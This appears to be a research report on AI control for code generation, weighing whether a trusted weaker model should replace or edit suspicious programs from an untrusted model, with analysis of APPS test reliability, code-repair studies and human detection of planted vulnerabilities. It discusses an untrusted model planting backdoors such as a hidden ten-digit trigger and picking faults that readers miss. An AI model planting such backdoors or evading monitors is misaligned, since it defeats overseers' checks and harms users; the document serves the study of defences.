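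Now suppose the trusted model edits the suspicious programs instead. Edited programs solve 60 percent of the problems, fewer than the originals because the editor sometimes breaks working code, and editing removes 80 percent of the faults in flagged programs. Flagging 10 percent of the programs would give a safety of 48 percent. If the user lowers the threshold to flag 20 percent, which contain 75 percent of the faults, safety returns to 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 percent. Usefulness is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68 percent, one point higher than with replacement.

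If editing removes only 60 percent of the faults in the programs it is applied to, every faulty program has to be edited to reach the same safety. The user can ensure that only by editing every program. Usefulness then falls to 60 percent, seven points lower than with replacement.

Whether editing is better than replacing depends on how much further the user can lower the threshold when editing. Replacing a program lowers its usefulness by 30 points on average and editing lowers it by 10, so for the same total loss the user can edit three times as many programs, or 30 percent instead of 10 percent in the example. If the most suspicious 30 percent contain 80 percent of the faults, editing must remove at least three quarters of those faults to match the 60 percent removed by replacement (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6).

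The required removal rate depends on the quality of the suspicion score. With a useless score, tripling the number of flagged programs triples the number of faults caught, so editing does better than replacing if it removes more than a third of them. With an excellent score, under which the top 10 percent of programs already contain 95 percent of the faults, flagging more programs catches few additional faults, and an editor has to remove at least 95 percent to do as well as replacing. Editing works best when the trusted model is much better at repairing programs than at writing them and detection is mediocre. Replacing is better when detection is accurate or the user needs very high safety, because an editor that removes 80 percent of faults cannot raise safety above 80 percent, even if it edits every program.

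A user can also combine the methods by choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, counting both harm and lost usefulness, for each program, as in deferral with several experts. With *H* at 10 and an editor that removes 80 percent of the faults, it is best to accept a program if its chance of a planted fault is below 1.25 percent, edit it if the chance is between 1.25 and 10 percent, and replace it if the chance is above 10 percent. At 1.25 percent, the expected harm that an edit prevents (0.0125 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.1) equals the 10 points of usefulness that editing loses. At 10 percent, the expected harm that remains after an edit (0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2) equals the 20 points by which edited programs are more useful than replacements.

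### The Pareto frontier

Users who value safety differently will choose different thresholds, so a comparison at one threshold can mislead. Researchers instead compare many options and set aside those that are worse than another option on one measure and no better on the other. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier, where any gain in safety reduces usefulness and any gain in usefulness reduces safety. Madras and colleagues present some of their results this way, with accuracy and fairness as the two measures.

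The table shows several options from the invented example, with an editor that removes 80 percent of the faults in the programs it edits. The most suspicious 10, 20 and 30 percent of programs contain 60, 75 and 80 percent of the faults, respectively.

| Option | Safety | Usefulness | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0% | 70% | Yes |
| Replace 60% at random | 60% | 52% | No |
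| Replace the top 10% | 60% | 67% | No |
| Edit the top 20% | 60% | 68% | Yes |
| Replace the top 10% and edit the next 10% | 72% | 66% | Yes |
| Edit everything | 80% | 60% | No |
| Replace the top 30% | 80% | 61% | Yes |
| Replace everything | 100% | 40% | Yes |

Editing is better at moderate levels of safety, replacing is better at high levels, and combining them is better than either alone at levels in between. A frontier depends on which options someone has tried. For example, replacing the top 10 percent would be on it if the table had no rows for editing.

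A user who can put a figure on *H* can work out which point on the frontier is best. A user who would give up 21 points of usefulness to raise safety from 80 to 100 percent should replace everything, and anyone else should replace less. Two people with different values of *H* can therefore agree on the frontier and disagree about the threshold.

### Measuring safety against a deliberate adversary

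A figure such as "the top 10 percent contain 60 percent of the faults" is an average over a fixed collection of faults. Such an average is reasonable for accidental faults, but an untrusted model that can guess how the user inspects programs will plant the kind most likely to get through. The average then includes many faults that the model would never plant.

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions by parties whose results depend on each other, offers a more suitable measure. Let *π* be a protocol, such as "replace the top 10 percent", let *σ* be a choice open to the adversary, and let *F*(*π*, *σ*) be the share of planted faults that reach the final output. The worst-case safety of a protocol is 1 minus the largest value of *F* over all the adversary's choices. The best protocol is the one that makes this largest value as small as possible:

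min over π of ( max over σ of F(π, σ) )

This is the minimax value, where the user chooses a protocol first and the adversary then responds to it. The user considers only protocols above some minimum usefulness, because replacing all of the strong model's code would otherwise always be the best choice.

Suppose there are only two kinds of fault, A and B, and two readers who each flag 10 percent of the programs. The first reader catches 90 percent of the A faults and 30 percent of the B faults, and the second catches 20 percent of A and 80 percent of B. If both kinds are equally common, the first reader catches 60 percent on average and the second 50 percent. An adversary who knows which reader will check a program can choose the kind of fault that reader misses more often, which lowers the rates to 30 and 20 percent. If the user tosses a coin for each program to decide who reads it, and the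 adversary cannot see the result, the readers catch 55 percent of either kind on average. This is lower than the first reader's 60 percent, but the adversary cannot reduce it by choosing one kind of fault over the other.

Measuring safety by the worst case can be too pessimistic. The untrusted model may be harmless, or it may have too little information about the inspection to choose its attack well, and the user then gives up usefulness for unneeded protection. The argument for accepting this loss is that the user does not know whether the protection is needed. Usefulness should be measured as an average over a representative set of programming problems, because no adversary picks them.

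An experiment can only approximate the minimax value, because nobody can list every fault that a model could plant. The experimenter tries some faults and reports the lowest safety measured. An untried fault may do more damage, so the result is an upper limit on worst-case safety, and how informative it is depends on how thorough the search was.

With editing, a fault can get through either by escaping detection or by surviving the edit. The kind of fault that is hardest to detect may be easy for the editor to remove. Suppose one kind has a 90 percent chance of detection and then a 50 percent chance of removal, and another has a 50 percent chance of detection and then a 90 percent chance of removal. Safety is 45 percent against either kind, but multiplying the lowest detection rate by the lowest removal rate would give only 25 percent. An experimenter therefore has to run each kind of fault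 through both detection and editing, then take the worst result.

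## What passing the APPS tests shows

The calculations above count a problem as solved when a program passes every test, but an incorrect program can also pass every test. Published estimates of how often these false passes occur on APPS range from under 1 percent to 60 percent, and much of the difference comes from using different denominators.

### The benchmark's own check

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for false passes themselves. They were mainly concerned about problems with only two tests, and most of these problems come from Kattis. A wrong program is unlikely to pass both tests if the answers are long numbers, but a program that guesses at random passes one time in four if each answer is YES or NO. They checked by hand the programs from GPT-Neo, the best model in their paper, that had passed problems with two or three tests. Of the 12 programs that had passed two tests, 8 were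 wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that had passed three.

The paper nevertheless gives false positive rates of less than 1 percent. Its calculation starts from 890 problems with two tests, of which GPT-Neo truly solved 4. That leaves 886 problems it did not solve, and 8 false passes out of 886 is 0.9 percent. The same data therefore answer two questions very differently:

| Question | Two tests | Three tests |
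|---|---|---|
| How many of the wrong programs pass? | 8 of 886 (0.9%) | 1 of 760 (0.1%) |
| How many of the passing programs are wrong? | 8 of 12 (67%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

The first question is a normal one for a set of tests. *AutoCode* (2025), which describes a system for writing programming-contest tests, also uses the total number of wrong programs as the denominator. But someone who has a program that passed needs the answer to the second question. The low figure in the first row is mostly due to how bad GPT-Neo's programs were, since 878 of the 886 could not get through even two tests.

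The two rates are connected. If a model's programs are right with probability *a*, and a wrong program passes with probability *f*, then:

share of passes that are false = (1 − a)f / (a + (1 − a)f)

With *f* at 1 percent and *a* at 0.5 percent, about two thirds of the passes are false, as they were for GPT-Neo. If *a* rises to 50 percent and *f* stays the same, only 1 percent are false. A pass is therefore better evidence that a program is correct when a stronger model wrote it. The real improvement is probably smaller, because a strong model's wrong programs tend to be nearly right, and such programs pass more often.

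False passes also affected the published scores. GPT-Neo's strict accuracy over the whole test half was 1.12 percent, or 56 problems. If the hand check covered the same programs, at least 9 of those 56 were false passes, and the check left out the 38 that had passed more than three tests. The thinly tested problems, 890 with two tests and 765 with three, would make up about a third of the test half.

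Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that a correct program would never fail a test, because the tests come from websites with many users. This assumption is reasonable for tests that thousands of programmers have already used, but later researchers who generated their own tests could not make it.

### AlphaCode's estimates

DeepMind's AlphaCode writes a very large number of programs for each contest problem and submits a few of them. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) estimated how many passing programs were wrong (false passes). For each benchmark, they randomly picked 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter version of their model had solved and examined one passing program for each. The benchmarks were APPS, HumanEval (164 short handwritten exercises) and their own collection, CodeContests, which they checked both before and after improving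 its tests.

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, improved tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

APPS had, on average, nearly three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval, but twice the rate of false passes. Li and colleagues point out that some problems can have very few tests even when the average is high, and that many tests may cover similar cases. APPS problems are also harder, so a model has more ways to get them wrong.

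The 60 percent figure does not apply to every model. With 50 programs, the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way. More importantly, the model had 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem. Suppose it cannot solve a certain problem, but one in 1,000 of its wrong programs passes the tests by luck. In 10,000 attempts it will produce about ten false passes, and the problem will count as solved. With a single attempt, it would almost always fail. Li and colleagues note that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the rate. The rate should therefore be well below 60 percent in an experiment that takes one program per problem from a much stronger model, although these data do not show how far below.

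To improve the CodeContests tests, Li and colleagues made small random changes to existing inputs, such as raising or lowering a number or swapping two characters. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They stopped at 200 new tests for a problem or after 10 hours of computing. They also kept a problem in the evaluation sets only if it had at least five hidden or generated tests, with at least two different correct outputs among them, so that a program that always prints YES could not pass. Together, these changes cut false passes from 62 percent (31 of 50 programs) to 4 percent (2 of 50).

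Many of the remaining passes were what Li and colleagues call slow positives, programs that give the right answers but would take too much time or memory on the largest inputs the problem allows. For example, the GPT-2 program that checks every substring for evenness passed all its tests because its inefficiency matters only on long strings. Codeforces does not display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the tests researchers can collect from it are mostly short, and so are new tests made by slightly changing them. Efficient and inefficient programs take almost the same time on such small inputs. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, found that correct programs needed only 0.088 seconds on average for the original CodeContests tests.

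### Faults that the contest sites missed

The APPS tests come from contest websites, and even the sites' own judging lets faulty programs through. On Codeforces, competitors can earn points by "hacking" a rival's program, which means finding an input that breaks it after it has passed the site's initial tests. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collected the results of 1,002,339 attempts, of which 393,382 succeeded. Removing the successful attempts whose inputs the site had abbreviated left 288,617 error-inducing tests for 5,578 problems. Most of the successful attempts made a program give a wrong answer, and most of the rest made it run out of time.

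Hort and Moonen also describe an earlier study of AtCoder, another source of APPS problems. Its researchers ran randomly generated tests on 541,552 accepted programs and found wrong ones in 43.1 percent of 939 problems. The choice of denominator matters here too. There were about 577 accepted programs per problem, and one bad program was enough for a problem to count, so the share of accepted programs that were wrong may have been far smaller than 43 percent. (Hort and Moonen call a false pass a "false negative", while most of the other papers call it a "false positive".)

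Language models can now write many of the missing tests. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TestCase-Eval, which has 500 Codeforces problems and 100,000 wrong programs by human contestants. In one task, a model sees only the problem and writes general tests. Twenty tests from the best model, Qwen3-32B, caught 95.7 percent of the wrong programs, close to the 97.2 percent that two human experts achieved on a sample of 20 problems. In the other task, the model sees one wrong program and has one chance to write an input that makes it fail. The experts succeeded 93.3 percent of the time, and Qwen3-32B, again the best model, 43.8 percent. When the program's only fault was being too slow, Qwen3-32B succeeded 21.2 percent of the time.

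Broad testing is easier than finding a fault peculiar to one program, because contestants tend to make similar mistakes and a varied set of inputs catches most of them. A peculiar fault needs an input aimed at that program. Models have become better at finding such inputs too. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had models look for inputs that would make incorrect programs fail after a benchmark's existing tests had let them through. The models could run code and revise their attempts over several rounds. DeepSeek V3.2 found failing inputs for 64.8 percent of the programs, but for only 23.8 percent with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

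Stronger tests lower the scores of good models as well. In *OJBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 232 problems from Chinese national and international student contests, with the organisers' complete tests, about 32 per problem. Every model's score, including those of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell as they used more of the tests. The fall is informative because the scores could have stayed level, though they could not have risen, since a program that passes all the tests also passes any subset of them.

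Shi and colleagues measured such a drop. With their added tests, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3 to 81.6 percent, so about 2 percent of its passes had been false. The score of Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0 to 47.5 percent, so about 7 percent of its passes had been false. The tests they started with were already much better than those in APPS, so the share of false passes for these models would probably be higher on APPS.

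### Added tests can reject correct programs

A low rate of false passes alone does not show that tests are good, because tests that reject every program have no false passes either. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the CodeContests tests on 1.72 million programs written by people and already marked as right or wrong. On more than 4,000 of about 10,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90 percent of the correct programs.

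There were two main reasons. First, only 67.1 percent of the generated tests followed the input rules of their problems. For example, a program might have to order a list of tasks so that each comes after the tasks it depends on, with a guarantee that such an order exists. A random change to the input can make two tasks depend on each other, so that no order is possible and a correct program may crash or print nonsense. Second, many problems have several right answers, such as two equally good orders, and the benchmark accepted only the stored one.

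Wang and colleagues had one language model write a program that produces inputs for each problem, and another write a program that checks whether those inputs obey the problem's rules. A third program judges the answers when a problem has several right ones. With about 25 of these tests per problem, over 80 percent more problems could be marked reliably than with the original 101 tests.

Even with valid inputs, it can be hard to tell who is wrong when a supposedly correct program fails a new test. Shi and colleagues compared several sets of tests after removing the invalid inputs from all of them. These are their results for 1,000 problems with a single right answer:

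| Tests | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 76.3% | 99.0% |
| CodeContests+ | 85.7% | 96.0% |
| CodeContests+ with added attacks | 96.3% | 95.9% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the fall in the last column is a correction, because some programs marked as correct have bugs that nobody had found. This is plausible, since Codeforces users have broken many accepted programs. Human experts also inspected 600 of the added tests and found all of them valid. But almost all of the fall happened between the first two rows, before the attacks were added, so that inspection does not explain it. The attacks caught another 10.6 percent of the wrong programs and rejected only 0.2 percent more of the programs marked as correct.

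Chambon and colleagues were more cautious. They treated a new failure as a sign that the test, the program's label or the problem might be at fault, and discarded whatever they could not trust. In a sample of 257 CodeContests problems, they found 81 where the original tests passed more than 5 percent of the wrong programs. Their cleaning reduced 12,275 problems to 2,723. *VeriContest* (2026) avoids some of the doubt by taking the expected outputs from programs mathematically proved to meet a formal description of the task. It has an average of 246 such tests per problem, and they run 99.6 percent of the lines in the proven programs.

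APPS has had no comparable overhaul that everyone uses, and researchers still use the original. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), for example, judges programs for 300 APPS problems by whether they pass all the hidden tests.

### Usefulness and honest faults in an APPS experiment

Strict accuracy overstates usefulness because it counts false passes as successes. The error probably differs between the two models, since the weaker model lost a larger share of its passes in the results of Shi and colleagues. Suppose the untrusted model passes on 70 percent of the problems and 5 percent of its passes are false, while the trusted model passes on 40 percent and 20 percent of its passes are false. The true figures are then 66.5 and 32 percent, a gap of 34.5 points instead of 30, so replacing a program loses more usefulness than the measured pass rates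 indicate. Slow positives could add to this error if the weaker model uses simple, inefficient methods more often.

The tests can also mismeasure the effect of editing. If no test covers a rare input, an editor's score stays the same whether it repairs an honest mistake on that input or introduces one.

False passes also complicate the measurement of safety. A program that passes every test but fails on a few unusual inputs differs from a backdoored program only in intent, and Codeforces contestants wrote thousands of such programs while trying to win. Suppose that, out of 1,000 programs that pass the tests, 10 have planted faults and 50 have honest ones. A reader who finds every fault but cannot judge intent will flag 60 programs, 50 of which have no backdoor. Replacing those 50 does little harm because they were wrong anyway, but since they passed the tests, replacing them is measured as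 a loss of usefulness.

An experimenter who knows the trigger can avoid only part of this confusion. If the trusted model's replacement gives a wrong answer on the trigger input, that may be an ordinary bug, and counting it as a surviving backdoor would understate safety. Running the program on similar inputs helps to separate the two cases. A program that also fails when one of the ten trigger digits is changed probably has an ordinary bug.

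More tests would also help. Most APPS problems come with human solutions, so an experimenter could generate new inputs and keep those on which the solutions agree, as Li and colleagues did. The experimenter would first check that the inputs obey the problem's rules. These tests should expose many of the accidental faults, but they would rarely catch a planted one like the ten-digit trigger, which random inputs almost never set off. A larger share of the remaining faults would then be deliberate.

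## What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write and repair in 2023

The worse the trusted model is at solving problems, the more usefulness a user loses by replacing the strong model's program. In 2023 a natural pair to compare was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and GPT-3.5, the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Editing depends on how well the trusted model can repair existing programs, a separate skill that researchers were only starting to measure.

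### Solve rates on APPS

In September 2023 a working group on computing education ran both models on almost the whole test half of APPS, with one attempt per problem. Its report, *The Robots are Here* (2023), gives these shares of problems for which the program passed every test:

| Level | Problems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 974 | 44.5% | 62.9% | 18.4 |
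| Interview | 2,972 | 18.7% | 35.8% | 17.1 |
| Competition | 1,000 | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.6 |
| All | 4,946 | 21.0% | 36.1% | 15.1 |

Only two years earlier, the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tried had solved about 4 percent of the introductory problems.

The exact figures are less reliable than they look. The working group ran at most 25 tests per problem, so it probably passed some wrong programs that more tests would have caught. It also required each output to match the stored answer exactly, so a correct program could fail on a problem with several right answers. The group thought there was a large chance that the models had seen solutions to these public problems in training. Small details of the prompt also affected the results. In a first trial, many programs failed only because the model wrote a function when the tests expected a program that reads its own input.

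Other researchers got much higher scores with GPT-4. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, lists a 2023 method that used GPT-4 and scored 71.1, 55.0 and 23.3 percent on the three levels. Some of the improvement may come from a different choice of problems. Even so, the 19-point difference between the two GPT-4 scores on interview problems is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the table. An experimenter who gives the untrusted model an elaborate set-up and the trusted model a bare prompt will therefore find that replacement reduces performance more than it has to.

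Chance also affects the results. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, asked ChatGPT five times for a solution to each of 500 APPS problems. At the default setting, for 51 percent of the problems, no test produced the same output from all five programs. Such variation can average out in a score over thousands of problems, but may not in a comparison on a few dozen.

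### The price of replacement

With a gap of 15 points, replacing a random 10 percent of GPT-4's programs with GPT-3.5's would lower usefulness by about 1.5 points. Replacing 100 programs loses about 18 solved problems at the introductory level and about 6 at the competition level, because GPT-4 solved few competition problems. As a share of the problems GPT-4 solved, however, the loss grows with difficulty, from 29 percent at the introductory level to 52 percent at the competition level.

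Replacement is much less attractive to a user who runs the tests first and considers only programs that pass. GPT-3.5 could have solved at most 58 percent of the problems that GPT-4 solved (21.0 divided by 36.1), and only if it solved nothing that GPT-4 missed. Replacing a passing program would therefore produce a failing one at least 42 percent of the time. If one backdoor does as much harm as ten lost solutions, the chance of a backdoor needed to justify replacement rises from 1.5 percent to at least 4.2 percent. Editing is more useful to such a user, provided that the editor leaves working code intact.

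### Newer scores

The most recent APPS scores, in *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), are for fairly small open models and cover only the two easier levels. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 61.2 percent of the introductory problems and 31.5 percent of the interview problems, close to GPT-4's results in 2023. Devstral-Small solved 48.0 and 16.0 percent, close to GPT-3.5's. An experimenter could now roughly recreate the 2023 gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with these two models, which run on local hardware.

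Nobody appears to have published APPS scores for the leading models of 2026, but exercises of this kind are no longer very difficult for them. On the contest problems in *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code at least 95.8 percent of the time at every level of difficulty. If the trusted model is that good too, replacing the strong model's code with the trusted model's sacrifices almost no performance.

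The gap reappears on harder tasks. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a way to make harder versions of contest problems that models have mastered. On the 91 resulting problems, scores ranged from 27.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 62.6 percent for GPT-5.5. On *DevBench* (2026), which tests code completion in six programming languages, the leading models scored between 40 and 44 percent, the compact GPT-5.4 Nano 27.1 percent and the small open model Qwen3.6-27B 18.0 percent. The leaders were 13 to 17 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Nano, about the same distance as between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on APPS. Models have improved enormously since 2023, but replacing a strong model's code with a weaker model's still sacrifices considerable performance on tasks the weaker model finds hard.

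### Repair compared with a fresh attempt

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested how well language models correct their own programs. They picked 300 APPS tasks at random, in proportion to the levels in the test half: 60 introductory, 180 interview and 60 competition. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Generation.** A model writes one or more programs from the problem description.
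2. **Execution.** A computer runs each program on all the tests. If any program passes them all, the procedure stops. Otherwise the computer returns an error message, which contains either the details of a crash or an input with the wrong output and the right one.
3. **Feedback.** A model reads the problem, the program and the error message, and explains in words what is wrong.
4. **Repair.** A model uses all of this to write a corrected program.

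Each repair uses an attempt that could have gone to a new program, so Olausson and colleagues compared repair with generating an equal number of fresh programs from the same model. When GPT-4 wrote ten first drafts and repaired each once, for up to 20 programs, it solved 1.05 times as many tasks as it did with 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two first drafts and repaired each ten times, for up to 22 programs, it solved 0.97 times as many as it did with 22 fresh ones.

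Olausson and colleagues' explanation is that with more first drafts, one is more likely to be nearly right. Ten attempts to repair a draft based on the wrong idea may all keep that idea. Across all the arrangements, GPT-4's best gain was 8 percent. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only with the largest numbers of first drafts, although its best gain on competition problems was 34 percent. These comparisons count programs but not the text of the explanations, which also takes computing time to generate. When the researchers counted all the generated text, they found the same general pattern.

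A master's thesis from the same summer, *Dr. Boot* (van der Vleuten, 2023), reached a similar conclusion. It found that training small models to repair code also made them better at writing programs in a single attempt, but that when the models were used, repairing was probably worse than generating the same number of new solutions.

Fresh attempts do well in these comparisons partly because ChatGPT's answers vary so much between requests, and partly because the tests show which attempt succeeded. The results show that even the strongest model in 2023 gained little from repairing its own work, but they do not show that editing is a poor choice in the APPS scheme, where a fresh attempt is a less obvious alternative. A new program from the untrusted model may contain another backdoor, and one from the trusted model amounts to replacement.

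### Finding a fault and fixing it

A repair can fail because the model misunderstands the error or because it cannot write the correction. Olausson and colleagues separated these causes by having one model explain the error and another repair the code. The table shows the share of repairs on APPS that passed all the tests.

| Explanation by | Repair by | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
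|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 13.7% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 29.1% | 11.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 28.8% | 8.7% | 8.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-3.5's repair success rate more than doubled when GPT-4 explained the error and GPT-3.5 wrote the new code. Its overall rate then slightly exceeded GPT-4's. This does not show that GPT-3.5 was as good at repair, because GPT-4 was repairing its own failures, which were probably on harder problems, and it succeeded more than twice as often on competition tasks. Code Llama, a smaller open model, benefited even more on HumanEval's short exercises, where its success rate rose from 9.1 percent with its own explanations to 39.3 percent with GPT-4's.

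GPT-4's repairs succeeded more often with human help. Sixteen participants, 15 of them graduate students, explained what was wrong with 40 of its failing programs. Each program had two explanations by humans and two by GPT-4, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each. It succeeded 33.3 percent of the time with its own explanations and 52.6 percent with the human ones. Both rates are far above the 10.8 percent in the table, mainly because the sample was easier, with 14 of its 20 tasks at the introductory level. The participants could see the error message and GPT-4's explanations as well as the program.

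Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Only the human explanations ever expressed uncertainty. In one task, the winner of an election is the candidate with more votes than anyone else, but GPT-4's program also required the winner to have more than half of all the votes. In the example from the problem description, the leading candidate has 4 of 11 votes, so the program wrongly called for a runoff. GPT-4's explanation was that the program should accept exactly half as well as more than half, but 4 votes would still have been too few. The correct fix is to delete the extra condition, which is easy once someone has noticed that it does not belong there.

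A good explanation can make a large difference to repair. For one introductory program, all 50 repairs based on human explanations passed, while none of the 50 based on GPT-4's explanations did. But on an interview task and a competition task, every repair failed regardless of who had explained the error.

These experiments suggest that when a weak model edits a stronger model's code, locating a fault may be harder than fixing it. This is an inference, because Olausson and colleagues did not test a weak model repairing a strong model's programs. GPT-3.5 was correcting its own code, whose methods it presumably understood, and a stronger model's methods may be harder to follow. The experiments may also overstate how much of the difficulty lies in finding the fault, because an explanation of the fault can include part of the fix, such as advice to use a different algorithm. This matters less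 for a planted fault, which can often be fixed just by deleting something, as in the election program.

### A small editor for a large model's programs

In one experiment, a weak model edited a much stronger model's code, though only to correct unintentional errors. In *Self-Edit*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an editor with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and used it on programs written by nine models. The largest was a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as the editor.

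Zhang and colleagues' method runs each program on one example test from the problem description and records the result in a short comment. This is either a note that the program passed, the input with the expected and actual outputs, or the line that caused a crash. An editor model then reads the problem, the program and the comment and writes a new program. They trained a separate editor for each large model because different models make different mistakes. Smaller models, for instance, wrote more programs with syntax errors.

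On the APPS test half, editing raised the share of problems that GPT-3 solved from 7.48 to 7.94 percent, a net gain of 23 problems out of 5,000. On 598 easier problems held out from the training half, the share rose from 26.6 to 32.4 percent. A model of the same size and type as the editor, trained to write programs from scratch, solved only 0.20 percent of the test half. Replacing all of GPT-3's programs with that model's would have lowered the share solved to that level, whereas editing them all raised it slightly. This is good evidence that a model can improve programs that it could not have written. The editor fixed more programs than it broke, but the net figure does not show how many it broke.

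GPT-3, a stronger editor, did better. Using the same comments to edit its own programs, it raised its score to 8.94 percent, a net gain of 73 problems. Olausson and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues did not count the compute used for repair, although the smaller editor adds little to the compute needed to run GPT-3.

The editor needed the comments to improve results on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues trained another editor without them, using programs from a small model. With ten attempts per problem on the test half, the normal editor raised the share of problems solved from 0.4 to 1.2 percent, while the editor without comments left it at 0.4 percent. On the easier held-out problems, the editor without comments still raised the single-attempt score from 4.8 to 9.4 percent, compared with 11.4 percent for the normal editor. Some mistakes, probably including syntax errors, can evidently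 be found from the code alone. A second round of editing lowered the scores on the test half, perhaps because the editor had learned to correct another model's programs and was now correcting its own.

An editor that relies on test results also needs correct tests. Van der Vleuten found faulty example tests in the training half of APPS, from which Zhang and colleagues took their training programs. A faulty test can lead to a comment saying that a correct program is wrong, and an editor that follows the comment may then break the program.

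Later work on code repair still uses APPS. *NL-Debugging* (2025) uses natural language as an intermediate step in debugging and includes 100 APPS problems from each level. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* leaves out HumanEval because modern models solve almost all of it, but keeps APPS. Both score the final program on the hidden tests, so removing a backdoor that those tests never trigger would not change the score. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, notes that researchers evaluated most of these techniques on models that newer ones have since overtaken, so it is uncertain how much a current small model gains from the methods of 2023.

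### Repair when no test fails

In the experiments by Olausson and colleagues, every repair begins with a failing test. A program with the ten-digit trigger passes all its tests, so their procedure would accept it at the second step without having a model look for a fault. Self-Edit also edits programs that pass, but the comment given to its editor would show only that the program had passed the example test.

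One way a failing test helps is by giving the editor a clue about where to look. If an editor learned that the program for even substrings gives the wrong total for a string with a particular ten-digit opening, it would only have to search the code for those digits. GPT-3.5 could probably have done that in 2023. Without the clue, the editor has to notice from the code alone that one line has no purpose. The closest evidence is Self-Edit without comments, where the benefit disappeared on hard problems, but the comparison is imperfect. An honest mistake usually lies in the method itself, while a planted trigger is an addition that may look out of place. However, whoever plants the trigger can disguise it.

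The second kind of help is confirmation that a repair has worked. GPT-3.5's 4.7 percent success rate is more useful when tests can identify the successes. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one working repair 38 percent of the time, and the user would know which one to keep. The real figure would be lower because the successes cluster on the easier programs. A program with a planted fault passes the tests both before and after a successful edit, so the user has to accept one edit without knowing whether it removed a fault. The editor therefore needs a high success rate on a single try.

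Most of this research does not measure the damage that repair can do to working programs. Olausson and colleagues repaired only programs that had failed, so a mistaken repair could do no damage. In the APPS scheme, most of the programs that reach the editor may be free of planted faults. In the human study, 40 percent of GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate, even though GPT-4 had written the code itself and had an error message to work from. An editor that looks for faults in working code without an error message is likely to find some that do not exist, and each unnecessary correction can break the program.

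A trusted model may be able to remove a fault from a program without finding it. If asked for the simplest program that uses the same method, it might rewrite the single pass along the string and leave out the line with the ten digits because the method does not need it. The trusted model then avoids the harder half of the task, which is finding the fault, but it has to write more of the program itself. GPT-3.5 solved 44.5 percent of introductory problems without help, so it might have managed this on those problems with a strong model's solution to follow. On competition problems, of which it solved 5.2 percent, it would probably have had to copy long passages that it did not understand, and these could include the trigger.

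## How often readers find faults planted in short programs

Replacing and editing act only on programs that a reader has flagged, so a backdoor that the reader misses reaches the user unchanged. The earlier calculations used an invented figure for how well readers do, assuming that the most suspicious 10 percent of programs contain 60 percent of the planted faults. Researchers measure how well real readers do by planting faults in short programs and counting how many a person or a language model finds.

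### Human reviewers

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment of this kind with 150 people. Most were software engineers, 71 percent had at least three years of professional experience, and 65 percent reviewed code every day. Each person reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which handled user registration for a web service. The researchers had planted two well-known kinds of security vulnerability in it, and asked the reviewers to assume that the code passed all its tests. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both.

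The instructions differed between four randomly chosen groups:

| Instructions | Found the first vulnerability | Found the second vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| Look for security problems, using a general checklist of 22 items | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Look for security problems, using a checklist of 7 items written for this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |
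| Everyone | 55 of 150 (37%) | 80 of 150 (53%) |

The overall rates of 37 and 53 percent depend on how many reviewers were in each group. Reviewers found the vulnerabilities 3 and 21 percent of the time without the security instruction, and about 46 and 62 percent of the time with it. The checklists made no significant difference, although both included items about the two vulnerabilities.

With the instruction, 84 of 117 reviewers (72 percent) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 8 of 33 (24 percent) without it, so reviewers who had the instruction were three times as likely to succeed. Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of finding at least one were 84 to 33 (about 2.5) with the instruction and 8 to 25 (0.32) without it.

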